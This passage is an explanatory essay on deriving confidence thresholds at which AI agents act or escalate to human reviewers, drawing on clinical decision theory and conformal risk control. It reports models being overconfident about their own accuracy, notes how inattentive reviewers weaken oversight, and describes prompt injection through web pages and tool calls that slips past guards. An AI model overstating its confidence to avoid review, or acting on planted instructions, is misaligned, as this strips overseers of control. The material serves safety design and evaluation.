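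The formula also gives the cost ratio at which a given threshold is optimal. The charging-station agent described earlier repairs a charger without waiting for a human if its confidence is at least 0.85. That threshold is optimal if a wrong repair costs 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7, times as much as asking an operator. If the ratio were 50, the optimal threshold would be 0.98.

A threshold of 75% is the lowest probability of being right at which acting is worthwhile. Most of the actions that pass will have a higher probability, so the threshold doesn't predict how often the agent will be right when it acts.

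This derivation assumes that *p* is the true probability. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the agent's estimate shifts the effective threshold by the size of the bias, and that a larger bias in either direction costs more. At a cost ratio of 4, an agent that overestimates its chance of being right by 10 percentage points will take actions that are only 65% likely to be right, for which acting costs 1.4 times as much as escalating. At a ratio of 1,000, overestimating by one point leads it to take actions that are 98.9% likely to be right, for which acting costs 11 times as much.

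### Chow's rejection rule and the treatment threshold

Engineers and doctors arrived at the same rule decades ago. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that can reject an input instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates the rule for two classes. If a mistake costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the system should choose a class only if that class has a probability above 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, the system chooses the first class if that class's probability is above 0.8, chooses the second if it is below 0.2, and otherwise rejects the input. This is the formula above, with *c* as the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of a mistake.

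Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate at each threshold. Suppose engineers lower a threshold from 0.80 to 0.78 and 5% of all cases move from rejected to accepted. If the probabilities are accurate, between 20% and 22% of those cases are errors, so the overall error rate rises by about one percentage point. This forecast requires no labeled cases. Engineers could forecast the harm from lowering an agent's threshold in the same way, then compare the forecast with what happened to test whether the scores were calibrated.

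In medicine, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a threshold for treating a patient who may or may not have a disease. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set it out, *B* is how much better off a patient with the disease is if treated, and *H* is how much worse off a patient without the disease is if treated. Treatment does more good than harm on average when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, where *p* is the probability of disease. The threshold is therefore

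*P_t* = 1/(1 + *B*/*H*)

*How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a sore throat that may be a streptococcal infection. If an antibiotic helped a patient with the infection four times as much as it harmed a patient without it, the doctor should prescribe it when the probability of infection is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

For an agent, "treating" means acting, and "having the disease" means that the action is correct. A correct action saves the cost of an escalation, so *B* = *c_l*. A wrong action costs *c_w* where an escalation would have cost *c_l*, so *H* = *c_w* − *c_l*. Substituting these into *P_t* gives 1 − *c_l*/*c_w* again. The antibiotic's threshold is low because a needless prescription does little harm, while an agent's is usually high because a correct action saves only the cost of an escalation.

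Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of testing first, which creates two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between, basing the decision on the result. An agent can often run a test too. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each shell command in an isolated container, passes the effects to a separate model, and restores the container to its earlier state if that model blocks the command.

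If such a check were perfect and cost *k*, the agent would incur *k* every time, plus *c_l* whenever the check found a problem. Checking would have a lower expected cost than escalating at once if *p* > *k*/*c_l*, and a lower expected cost than acting at once if *p* < 1 − *k*/(*c_w* − *c_l*). With a cost ratio of 4 and a check that costs 0.3 times as much as an escalation, the agent should escalate at once when *p* is below 30%, check first when it is between 30% and 90%, and act without checking when it is above 90%. A rule with a single threshold at 75% would escalate many actions that the check could have cleared.

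### Reviewers who make mistakes

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model assumes that the human always decides correctly. Suppose instead that the reviewer errs with probability *h*, and that the reviewer's mistakes cost as much as the agent's. Escalating then costs *c_l* + *h c_w* on average, and the agent should act if

*p* > 1 − *h* − *c_l*/*c_w*

With a cost ratio of 4 and a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%. With a ratio of 1,000 and a reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time, it falls from 99.9% to 94.9%. When mistakes are very expensive, the cost of the reviewer's labour hardly affects the threshold, and roughly speaking, whichever of the agent and the reviewer is less likely to be wrong should decide.

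A fixed *h* suits a reviewer who decides from scratch, such as a doctor who chooses a drug without seeing the agent's choice. People who supervise coding agents usually see a proposed command and approve or deny it, so they can let a harmful command through only when the agent has proposed one. If such a reviewer denies a share *s* of the wrong proposals and approves all the right ones, then *h* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*), and the condition for acting becomes

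*p* > 1 − *c_l*/(*s c_w*)

| Wrong proposals the reviewer denies | Threshold at a cost ratio of 4 | Threshold at a cost ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.8% |
| 25% | 0% | 99.6% |
| 5% | none (always act) | 98.0% |

Escalating to an inattentive reviewer is not worthwhile when a mistake would cost little. But if a mistake would be expensive, most uncertain actions are worth escalating even to a reviewer who catches only one wrong proposal in twenty, because the two minutes of labour cost very little by comparison.

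In both versions of the formula, worse reviewers lead to a lower threshold, so the agent acts alone more often. This shows only that escalating to such a reviewer achieves little, and it is not an argument for autonomy. Suppose the agent is 95% likely to be right, the cost ratio is 1,000 and the reviewer catches 5% of wrong proposals. If the escalation itself costs 1, the expected total cost is 50 for acting and 48.5 for escalating. If refusing the task would cost 10, refusing is much better than either. A deployer who finds that reviewers are inattentive should therefore consider refusals, better reviews or ways to make the action reversible before lowering the threshold.

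It is hard to tell from approval rates how attentive reviewers are. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Perfect reviewers would also approve 93% if that share of the proposed commands were acceptable. Estimating *s* requires knowing which proposals were wrong and how many of those the reviewers denied.

### Comparing rules when the costs are disputed

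The people who deploy an agent may disagree about whether a wrong action is 50 or 2,000 times as bad as an escalation. Doctors have a similar problem because patients differ in how much they fear a missed cancer compared with an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) introduced a way to compare rules over a range of such preferences, using only the rules' test data.

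The method treats the threshold as a statement of preference. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This doctor's threshold is a 10% risk of cancer. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For each threshold, the method calculates the net benefit of a rule:

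net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

The first term is the share of all cases that the rule rightly stops. The second is the share that it wrongly stops, multiplied by an exchange rate *w*, which is the odds at the threshold (1/9 for this doctor). Stopping an agent's harmful action reduces the loss by *c_w* − *c_l*, and stopping an acceptable one adds a loss of *c_l*, so for an agent *w* = *c_l*/(*c_w* − *c_l*).

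The hypothetical rule from the first section stopped 80 of 100 harmful actions and 999 of 99,900 acceptable ones. We can compare it with letting every action run, which has a net benefit of zero by definition, and with escalating every action to a perfect reviewer. The unit of net benefit here is one harmful action stopped per 100,000 actions.

| Cost ratio | Confidence threshold it implies | Let everything run | Use the rule | Escalate everything |
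|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0 | −31 | −11,000 |
| 100 | 99% | 0 | 70 | −909 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0 | 79 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 0 | 80 | 90 |

At a cost ratio of 100, the rule is as good as one that stopped 70 harmful actions and no acceptable ones. At a ratio of 10, its 999 false stops outweigh the harm it prevents, and the deployer would do better to let every action run. The rule is the best of the three options whenever a harmful action costs between about 13.5 and 4,946 times as much as an escalation. Someone who thinks the ratio is 50 should therefore choose the rule, and so should someone who thinks it is 2,000.

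In this example, the rule's error rates are the same in every row. When a rule uses a probability, changing the threshold changes which cases it stops, so its sensitivity and false-positive rate vary along the decision curve. Vickers and colleagues plot such a curve for a hypothetical model that predicts prostate cancer. The model has the highest net benefit at all plotted thresholds except those below 2% or 3%, where giving everyone a biopsy is better. They stop the plot at 20% because they think no reasonable patient or doctor would require a higher risk before accepting a biopsy.

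If two rules' curves cross inside the disputed range, neither is best for everyone. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) suggests averaging the cost of each rule's errors over the plausible range. It also shows what familiar measures assume about costs. Accuracy treats a missed harmful action and a needless stop as equally bad. The Brier score is an equally weighted average over all values of *c_l*/*c_w* from 0 to 1, so cost ratios between 100 and 1,000 get only 0.9% of the weight. A guard with an excellent Brier score could therefore do badly at the thresholds that matter for dangerous actions.

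### The thresholds that language models use by default

Many agents have no explicit threshold and decide for themselves when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured where eight models from four families drew the line. The main tests used four sets of recorded human decisions: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved loans, whether crowd-workers labelled Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. (A fifth set, of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, was a robustness check. The models escalated 68% to 100% of those.)

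Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and predicted the human decision. The prompt usually included a hint about how predictable such cases were, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate at different levels of accuracy. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the line crosses 50%. The last column below gives the corresponding cost ratio, calculated with the formula.

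| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% escalation even at perfect accuracy. These figures are approximate because some models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose, so a straight line fits them poorly. But the differences between models are large and don't follow model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same prompt could see far fewer escalations without anyone deciding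 to accept more risk.

The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated as often without a hint as it did with a hint of 90%, they counted its self-estimate as 90%. The models were overconfident in 201 (66%) of the 304 combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%, but its self-estimates ranged from 38 points too low on some loan cases to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia cases. The method assumes that the hint affects escalation only through the model's estimate of its accuracy. If including a statistic in the prompt also makes a model more cautious in general, some of the apparent overconfidence comes from the method.

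Stating in the prompt how bad a wrong answer is relative to escalating helped some models. The researchers told two of them that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating. They scored a decision as right if the model escalated when accuracy was below 75% or acted when it was above.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
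| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen gained almost nothing from either change alone. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others, so their figures are less precise. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini got about one escalation decision in eight wrong, although the prompt contained everything it needed to apply the formula.

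Fine-tuning appeared to solve the problem. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B further on worked answers that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. The model then made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases, including cases about films, which were not in its training data.

This result depends on the accuracy being in the prompt. When the researchers removed that hint, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. The share of right decisions fell to about 84%. That figure overstates the model's ability, because at a cost ratio of 50 almost any plausible accuracy leads to the same decision. At a ratio of 4, where the accuracy matters most, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training taught the model to apply the formula, but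 not to estimate *p*. An agent about to delete a file has no such hint unless someone has measured how often deletions of this kind turn out well.

### What the formula assumes

Deriving a threshold this way assumes that someone can state the costs. Few people could say what a leaked password costs, and *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the equivalent ratio in medicine as typically subjective, varying among clinicians and among patients. Djulbegovic and colleagues write that clinicians have not widely used the treatment threshold because the values it gives seem implausibly far from those that doctors act on. The usual reply is that a hand-picked threshold also implies a cost ratio, which is 6.7 for a threshold of 0.85. Rough estimates of the costs are also enough. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi point out in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*,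 a commentary on Pauker and Kassirer's 1975 article, that the article uses sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with different values to see whether the conclusion changes.

One set of error costs can work well for a single kind of action, but an agent that takes many kinds of action needs costs set for each. A mistaken edit to a file with a backup may cost less than a review, while a mistaken message to a customer may cost thousands of times more. A single threshold for both must be wrong for at least one of them. The costs also have to match what the score measures. If a guard's score is the probability that an action is authorised, *c_w* is the average cost of an unauthorised action, including the many that do no damage. Setting *c_w* to the cost of a disaster would require a score that measures the probability of a disaster.

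**The probabilities are calibrated.** The measurements in the previous section show that they often aren't, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors. The remedy is again to choose the threshold on labelled cases, this time by adding up *c_l* for every escalation and *c_w* for every wrong action and keeping the threshold with the lowest total. As Flores and colleagues note, this amounts to recalibrating the model. The probabilities only need to be accurate enough to put each case on the right side of the threshold. Under Chow's rule with *c* = 0.2, for example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. But the higher the stakes, the more data the designer needs to check the threshold. At a threshold of 99.9%, it takes about 3,000 actions without a single mistake to show with 95% confidence that the error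 rate is below one in 1,000.

The formula treats each case as independent of the others. An agent may take a hundred actions in one session, and if it has misunderstood the task, many of them will be wrong together. Correlated mistakes don't by themselves invalidate the formula, because the average cost of a set of actions is still the sum of their individual average costs. But the formula can give the wrong threshold when one action changes the cost of another. Wrongly deleting a file does little harm while a backup exists and much more after the agent has deleted the backup, so a designer may need to treat the two deletions as one action with one threshold.

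Escalations also affect each other, because a reviewer can read only so many a day and may read the fiftieth less carefully than the first. Flores and colleagues distinguish decisions that people can make one at a time from those that share a fixed quota, such as beds in an intensive care unit. If reviewers can handle 40 cases a day, a threshold that escalates 200 won't work, even if it was carefully derived from costs. The agent should then escalate the 40 cases that would benefit most from review, which requires only that the scores rank the cases correctly. It also needs a safe way to handle the other 160.

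Using *c_l*, the cost of escalating, assumes that somebody is available to take the escalation. An agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask, and some tasks can't wait until morning. The designer should then replace *c_l* with the cost of the best remaining alternative, which may be to refuse, to wait or to do only the reversible part of the task. If a mistake costs 4 and leaving the job until morning costs 3, the threshold is 1 − 3/4, or 25%, so the agent should sometimes act even when it is probably wrong. That is reasonable if the delay really is that harmful, as it might be when a server is leaking data. But if the designer overestimates the cost of waiting, the threshold will be too low and the agent will act in some cases where it should wait.

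### Harms that may not have a price

Some critics object to assigning numbers to harm. Sengupta and Panda (2026), in *How Clinicians Think—and What AI Can Learn From It*, argue that many trade-offs in medicine can't be measured on a numerical scale. A patient may be sure that avoiding a stroke matters more than avoiding a daily pill, but have no stable answer to how many times more. If the numbers are noisy and two options are close, a small change in an estimate reverses the decision. Sengupta and Panda prefer rules that are checked in order, stopping at the first decisive sign. For example, a "red flag" symptom leads to immediate escalation however reassuring the other findings are. The earlier requirement that an agent ask before any irreversible action, whatever its confidence, is a rule of this kind.

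Decision curves partly answer this part of the objection, which is about measurement. If a rule is best at every cost ratio from 13.5 to 4,946, nobody needs a precise number. But decision curves don't resolve the problem if people can't agree on a range either. Sengupta and Panda are also right that a simple rule is easier to teach and audit, though their perspective article doesn't test whether patients do better under ordered rules than under rules based on numerical costs.

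There is also a moral objection that better measurement wouldn't resolve. A cost ratio of 1,000 makes one wrong action an acceptable exchange for 1,000 fewer reviews. If that action exposes a stranger's medical records, the company saves the reviews but the stranger bears the loss. Weighing one against the other assumes that a gain to one party can make up for harm to another, which many people reject when the person harmed never agreed to the risk. Gouvernet and colleagues report a related reluctance among clinicians to count costs, because a patient might get a worse treatment purely to save money. They also suggest that people accept the method more readily for decisions about populations than about individuals. Setting an agent's threshold involves both, since one company sets it for millions of actions and particular people suffer the mistakes.

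Defenders of pricing can reply that refusing to price a harm amounts to giving it an infinite price. The formula's threshold is then 100%, which no real score can justify, so the agent may never take an action that could cause that harm. But almost every action has some chance of causing it. An agent that can send email might send the wrong attachment, and a company that lets it send email has implicitly accepted some rate of that error.

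This reply makes a convincing case that a company can't avoid trade-offs everywhere, but it doesn't show that a price is the right tool for every action. A flat prohibition works when the forbidden actions are few, easy to recognise and rarely needed, such as deleting a production database. A company can forbid those and use the cost formula for ordinary edits and commands, where mistakes are frequent and mostly reversible. Actions like sending email fall in between, because an agent needs to take them and they can seriously hurt someone. People who could never agree on the price of an exposed medical record may still agree on what share of such mistakes a rule may let through, and set the threshold from that.

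## Setting the tolerated miss rate first

To set a threshold, a designer can first decide what share of harmful actions the rule may let through, then pick the threshold within that limit that stops the fewest acceptable actions. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) calls this the Neyman-Pearson paradigm and contrasts it with methods that need a numerical weight for how serious each kind of error is.

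Suppose a guard gives these results on a large set of labelled actions:

| Threshold | Harmful actions stopped | Acceptable actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 90% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 96% | 6% |
| 0.95 | 99% | 15% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 40% |

A designer who wants a sensitivity of at least 95% would choose a threshold of 0.90, without having to estimate the harm from a leaked password. A target of 99% would require a threshold of 0.95, and the false-positive rate would rise from 6% to 15%.

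The target still implies a judgment about how much worse a harmful action is than a needless stop. If 1% of the agent's actions are harmful, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 stops 3 more harmful actions in every 10,000, along with 891 more acceptable ones. That is 297 needless stops for each additional harmful action caught. Anyone who insists on catching 99% of harmful actions is therefore treating a harmful action as roughly 300 times as bad as an interruption. This calculation is worth doing before adopting a target.

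### Where medical targets come from

Rules for fractures, such as the Ottawa ankle rules, usually aim for a sensitivity close to 100%. This target is practical because an X-ray is quick and does little harm, and because doctors were already X-raying almost everyone. Many doctors also won't accept less. *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries* cites a 1998 survey in which 52% of emergency physicians said they would use a rule for head scans only if it was 100% sensitive, although no finite study can prove that a rule meets that standard.

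Chest pain is harder because the precautions are riskier. A doctor unsure about a patient's heart can order more tests or admit the patient, and either can cause complications. Alley and Mahler (2015) call the acceptable miss rate "a matter of considerable debate" and describe two early attempts to settle it. Pope and colleagues found that hospitals missed 2% to 4% of heart attacks and cases of unstable angina, and concluded that doing better would be difficult. Kline and colleagues calculated that 2% should be acceptable, because below that level further testing would do at least as much harm as good. Kline's figure comes from weighing harms against each other, much like the cost-based thresholds of the previous section.

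In 2018 the American College of Emergency Physicians adopted a limit of 1% to 2% on the miss rate for major adverse cardiac events within 30 days, which include deaths, heart attacks and procedures to restore blood flow to the heart. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, surveyed 126 people at an emergency medicine conference three years after the policy came out. Half would accept only 0.01% to 0.1%, and 31% were comfortable with the official range. Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues (2021) had surveyed attendees at the same conference in 2018, before the policy, and found that 47% would accept only the lower range. The policy doesn't seem to have changed many minds, although both surveys covered only those attendees who chose to respond.

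As with ankle X-rays, fear of lawsuits may be one reason. Samuels and colleagues note that missed heart attacks are the leading cause of malpractice claims. They also note that needless admissions do harm, since 4% of hospital patients catch an infection during their stay. With an AI agent, the company that sets the target may instead have an incentive to tolerate more misses, because it hears from users whose work the agent interrupts, while a miss may harm someone who doesn't use the agent.

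Asking the people at risk doesn't settle the tolerated miss rate either, because their answers can depend on how the risk is presented. Chen, Cooper and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring Patient Tolerance for Future Adverse Events*, asked 234 emergency patients with chest pain how high the risk of going home would have to be before they preferred admission. The average limit was 1 in 233 for risks expressed as percentages and 1 in 2,425 for risks expressed as counts of people. Patients who first saw a low risk also chose lower limits than those who first saw a high one. The researchers concluded that this method doesn't reveal a stable preference.

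People who agree on a tolerated miss rate may still disagree about what counts as a miss. *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score* found that 2.2% of the patients whom doctors sent home had a major cardiac event. Counting only deaths, heart attacks and emergency procedures would have lowered the figure to 0.5%. Anyone who sets a miss rate for an agent also has to decide what counts as harm, for example whether to include deleting a file that the user can restore from a backup.

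### Sensitivity and residual risk

The 1% to 2% in the chest-pain policy is the share of patients sent home who go on to have a cardiac event. This differs from the miss rate as used here, which is the share of patients with the condition whom doctors fail to identify. In a Canadian study cited by Hess and colleagues, for example, emergency departments misdiagnosed 4.6% of heart attacks.

The first quantity is a residual risk. For an agent, it is the share of harmful actions among those that the rule lets run:

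residual risk = (prevalence × miss rate) / share of all actions that the rule lets run

Residual risk depends on prevalence, so the same rule can meet a limit in one place and exceed it in another. *Comparison of usual care and the HEART score* cites a pooled sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 47.0% for the HEART score, which doctors use to decide who can go home. If 10% of patients will have a cardiac event, the residual risk among those sent home is 0.8%, which is within a 1% limit, but if 20% will, it rises to 1.7%. If only 1% will, a doctor could meet the limit by sending everyone home, even though the sensitivity would be zero.

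The hypothetical agent from the first section had a sensitivity of 80% and a prevalence of 0.1%, which left a residual risk of 20 harmful actions in 98,921, or about 0.02%. If prevalence rose to 10%, perhaps because an attacker had started planting instructions in web pages the agent reads, residual risk would rise to 2.2% under the same rule. A low residual risk may therefore show only that the agent has had few chances to do harm. A rule meant to protect against attacks needs a target for sensitivity on attacked cases.

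*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) reports two miss rates for agents that call tools. The first is the share of all values in tool calls that an attacker changed and the guard let through. The second is the share of attacked values that the guard let through. The first equals the second multiplied by the prevalence of attacks. In the paper's test data, 85% to 94% of the relevant values were under attack, so the two rates were similar, but in ordinary use they could differ a hundredfold.

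### How risk accumulates over a session

Even a small residual risk adds up over a long session. If each action has an independent probability *p* of causing harm, the probability of at least one harm in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, a session of 200 actions has about an 18% chance of causing harm at least once. To keep that chance below 1%, each action's risk would have to be about 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000.

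A designer can calculate the required sensitivity from such a limit. If 0.1% of proposed actions are harmful, the rule must have a sensitivity of 95% to cut the risk per action to 0.005%. If 1% are harmful, the same limit requires a sensitivity of 99.5%.

Errors in the same session are seldom independent. If an agent has misread its task, a guard that misses the agent's first harmful proposal may miss the rest for the same reason. With an average risk of 0.1% per action, the chance that a session contains harm is 18% if errors are independent, but it can be anywhere from 0.1% to 20% if they are not. It is 0.1% if one session in 1,000 consists entirely of harmful actions and the others contain none, and 20% if no session contains more than one harmful action.

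The expected number of harmful actions is the same in every case, one for every five sessions. Correlation concentrates them in fewer sessions, which may be better or worse. Two hundred wrong edits in one project might be easier to undo than single wrong edits in 200 projects, but 200 payments from one account could bankrupt its owner. A second guard also helps less when its errors are correlated with the first guard's. Two guards that each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones.

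### How many harmful cases a target requires

A guard that stops all 20 harmful test cases has an observed sensitivity of 100%, but a guard that misses one harmful action in ten would also stop all 20 in 12% of such tests.

To show a sensitivity of at least 95%, testers need enough cases that a worse guard would probably have missed one. A guard with a sensitivity of exactly 95% stops all of *n* independent cases with probability 0.95^*n*. This falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so 59 cases without a miss show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 95%. A target of 99% takes 299 cases. If the guard misses any, the testers need more:

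| Target sensitivity | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The testers must choose the number of cases before testing starts. If they keep adding cases until the guard passes, a bad guard gets several chances to pass.

The rule of three is a shortcut for tests without a miss: the true miss rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. It works because (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^−*np* when *p* is small, and e^−3 is about 0.05. With 300 cases the bound is 1%. (The refined Ottawa rule's 50 ankle fractures caught out of 50 show a sensitivity of at least about 94%.)

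These are counts of harmful cases, which may be hard to find. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, someone would have to review about 299,000 recorded actions to find 299. The cases also need to be independent. Suppose the 299 come from about 30 sessions with ten each, and the guard's errors within a session have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction for clustered data divides the number of cases by 1 + 9 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of 54 independent cases, too few even for a target of 95%.

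The table assumes that the designer fixed the threshold before seeing the test cases. A common mistake is to choose the threshold that just meets the target on the sample and then assume that it meets the target in general. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) uses simulations to show that this assumption fails. For example, if a designer meets a 95% target by setting the threshold so that exactly five of 100 harmful cases get through, the true miss rate has a 62% chance of exceeding 5%.

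The paper addresses this by ranking the harmful cases by score and calculating this probability exactly for each possible threshold. To keep it below 5%, the designer in the example can let only one of the 100 cases through. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) also notes that with too few held-out cases, no threshold on the list keeps the probability low enough. The minimum is again 59 and 299 cases for these two targets.

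### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give an algorithm that needs fewer cases but offers a weaker guarantee. To apply it to an agent, the designer first collects a calibration set of *n* harmful actions that played no part in building the score. For each action and each possible threshold, the loss is 1 if the rule would let the action through and 0 if it would stop it. The designer then picks the lowest threshold at which

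(number of calibration actions let through + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is the tolerated miss rate. With 299 harmful actions and α = 1%, the rule may let two of them through, because 3/300 is 1%.

The extra 1 in the numerator stands for the next harmful action, whose score is still unknown. The method assumes that this action is exchangeable with the others, so it is equally likely to take any place when all *n* + 1 are ranked by score. If the threshold lets *k* calibration actions through, the new one can get through only if it ranks among the top *k* + 1, which has probability at most (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1). The guarantee holds even if the score is useless, but the rule would then have to stop nearly every acceptable action too.

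The loss can be any bounded quantity, not just 0 or 1, as long as a stricter threshold never increases it. For example, it can be the money lost, up to a maximum *B*. The extra 1 then becomes *B*.

The guarantee covers the average over the calibration sets that the designer might have collected, so any single threshold can have a higher miss rate than the average. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used the algorithm to limit a program's misses to 10% of the polyp pixels in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have exceeded 10% in many of the splits.

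### Learn then Test

Many deployers would rather know that the one threshold they will use is probably safe. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers such a guarantee. The designer chooses a tolerated risk α and a tolerated chance of failure δ, and lists the candidate thresholds. For each candidate, the algorithm tests the hypothesis that the risk is above α. It calculates a p-value, which is the probability of getting calibration results at least this good if the risk were above α.

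Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will be approved by chance. One solution is to divide δ by the number of candidates. Another is fixed-sequence testing, which tests thresholds from strictest to most lenient, approves each one whose p-value is at most δ, and stops at the first that fails. The designer can then use the most lenient approved threshold, and the probability that its risk exceeds α is at most δ.

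This table compares the two algorithms for a tolerated miss rate of 1%, with δ = 5%:

| Harmful calibration cases | Conformal risk control may let through | Chance that its true miss rate exceeds 1% | Learn then Test may let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 37% | no threshold approved |
| 299 | 2 | 42% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 46% | 4 |
| 3,000 | 29 | 48% | 20 |

With more calibration cases, the miss rate under conformal risk control exceeds 1% slightly more often, but by a smaller margin. A company that deploys one agent to millions of users relies on a single threshold from one calibration set, so the guarantee from Learn then Test seems more relevant than one that holds on average over calibration sets.

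Learn then Test can also limit the residual risk among the actions that run. The original form of conformal risk control can't reliably do this, because a stricter threshold sometimes raises that risk by stopping more acceptable actions than harmful ones. In such cases, the original formula can fail by an arbitrary amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to losses that can rise as the threshold becomes stricter.

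Readers can't reliably tell from a method's name which guarantee a paper offers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses "CRC" for a fixed-sequence procedure with a failure probability. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters false claims out of image descriptions, also builds its "conformal risk control" on Learn then Test. It tests each threshold separately at a tolerated risk of 10% and calculates a bound of 17% that holds for all of them together.

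Both algorithms assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Conformal risk control requires exchangeability, and Learn then Test requires independent draws from one fixed distribution. A new model or an attacker who adapts to the guard can break either assumption.

### Guarantees for language-model agents

Researchers applied these methods to language models' safety measures before applying them to agents' actions. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025), for example, uses conformal risk control to limit a safety metric without access to the model's internals. Three papers from 2026 apply conformal risk control to agents, and their results depend heavily on each paper's definition of loss.

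In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a guard for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Their loss is 1 if an action is harmful and the guard lets it run. They average it over all proposed actions, including harmless ones, so the budget limits how often harm occurs and does not set the share of harmful actions the guard must catch. If 2% of proposals are harmful, a guard that stops none of them satisfies a budget of 5%. The statistical guarantee evidently didn't ensure less harm than having no guard. On 150 tasks designed to invite harm, the guarded agent had a harm rate of 4.37%, compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM, the unguarded agent it was built on. The guarded agent was much better at choosing the right response for a task (79.8% against 44.4%), and it intervened needlessly on only 0.42% of steps in harmless tasks.

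Rahman and colleagues calibrate a separate threshold for each kind of value in a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment, a password or the text of an email. They show that one budget for all values can hide a failure in the important ones. They tested a rule with an overall budget of 10% on InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks through the content that agents read. Malicious changes that got through made up only 2.9% of all values, harmless ones included, but the rule let through every recipient or account that an attacker had targeted. These were a small share of all values, so the overall rate stayed within the budget.

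Setting a separate miss-rate limit for each type of value requires enough examples of each type. Rahman and colleagues had 91 examples of credentials across six models. By the rule of three, a 1% limit with 95% confidence would take about 300 examples, and 91 support a limit of about 3%. They therefore pooled credentials with recipients and commands, which gives a guarantee for the group but not for credentials alone. They also acknowledge that values from the same session may be correlated, which would make their effective sample smaller.

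Their method reduced the attack success rate from 39.7% to zero in replays of recorded sessions, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. The share completed fell from 35.1% to 9.9% if a flagged call failed, and to 25.2% if the system could replace the suspicious value with a trusted one. A live agent might have found another way to finish some of the failed tasks, which a replay can't show.

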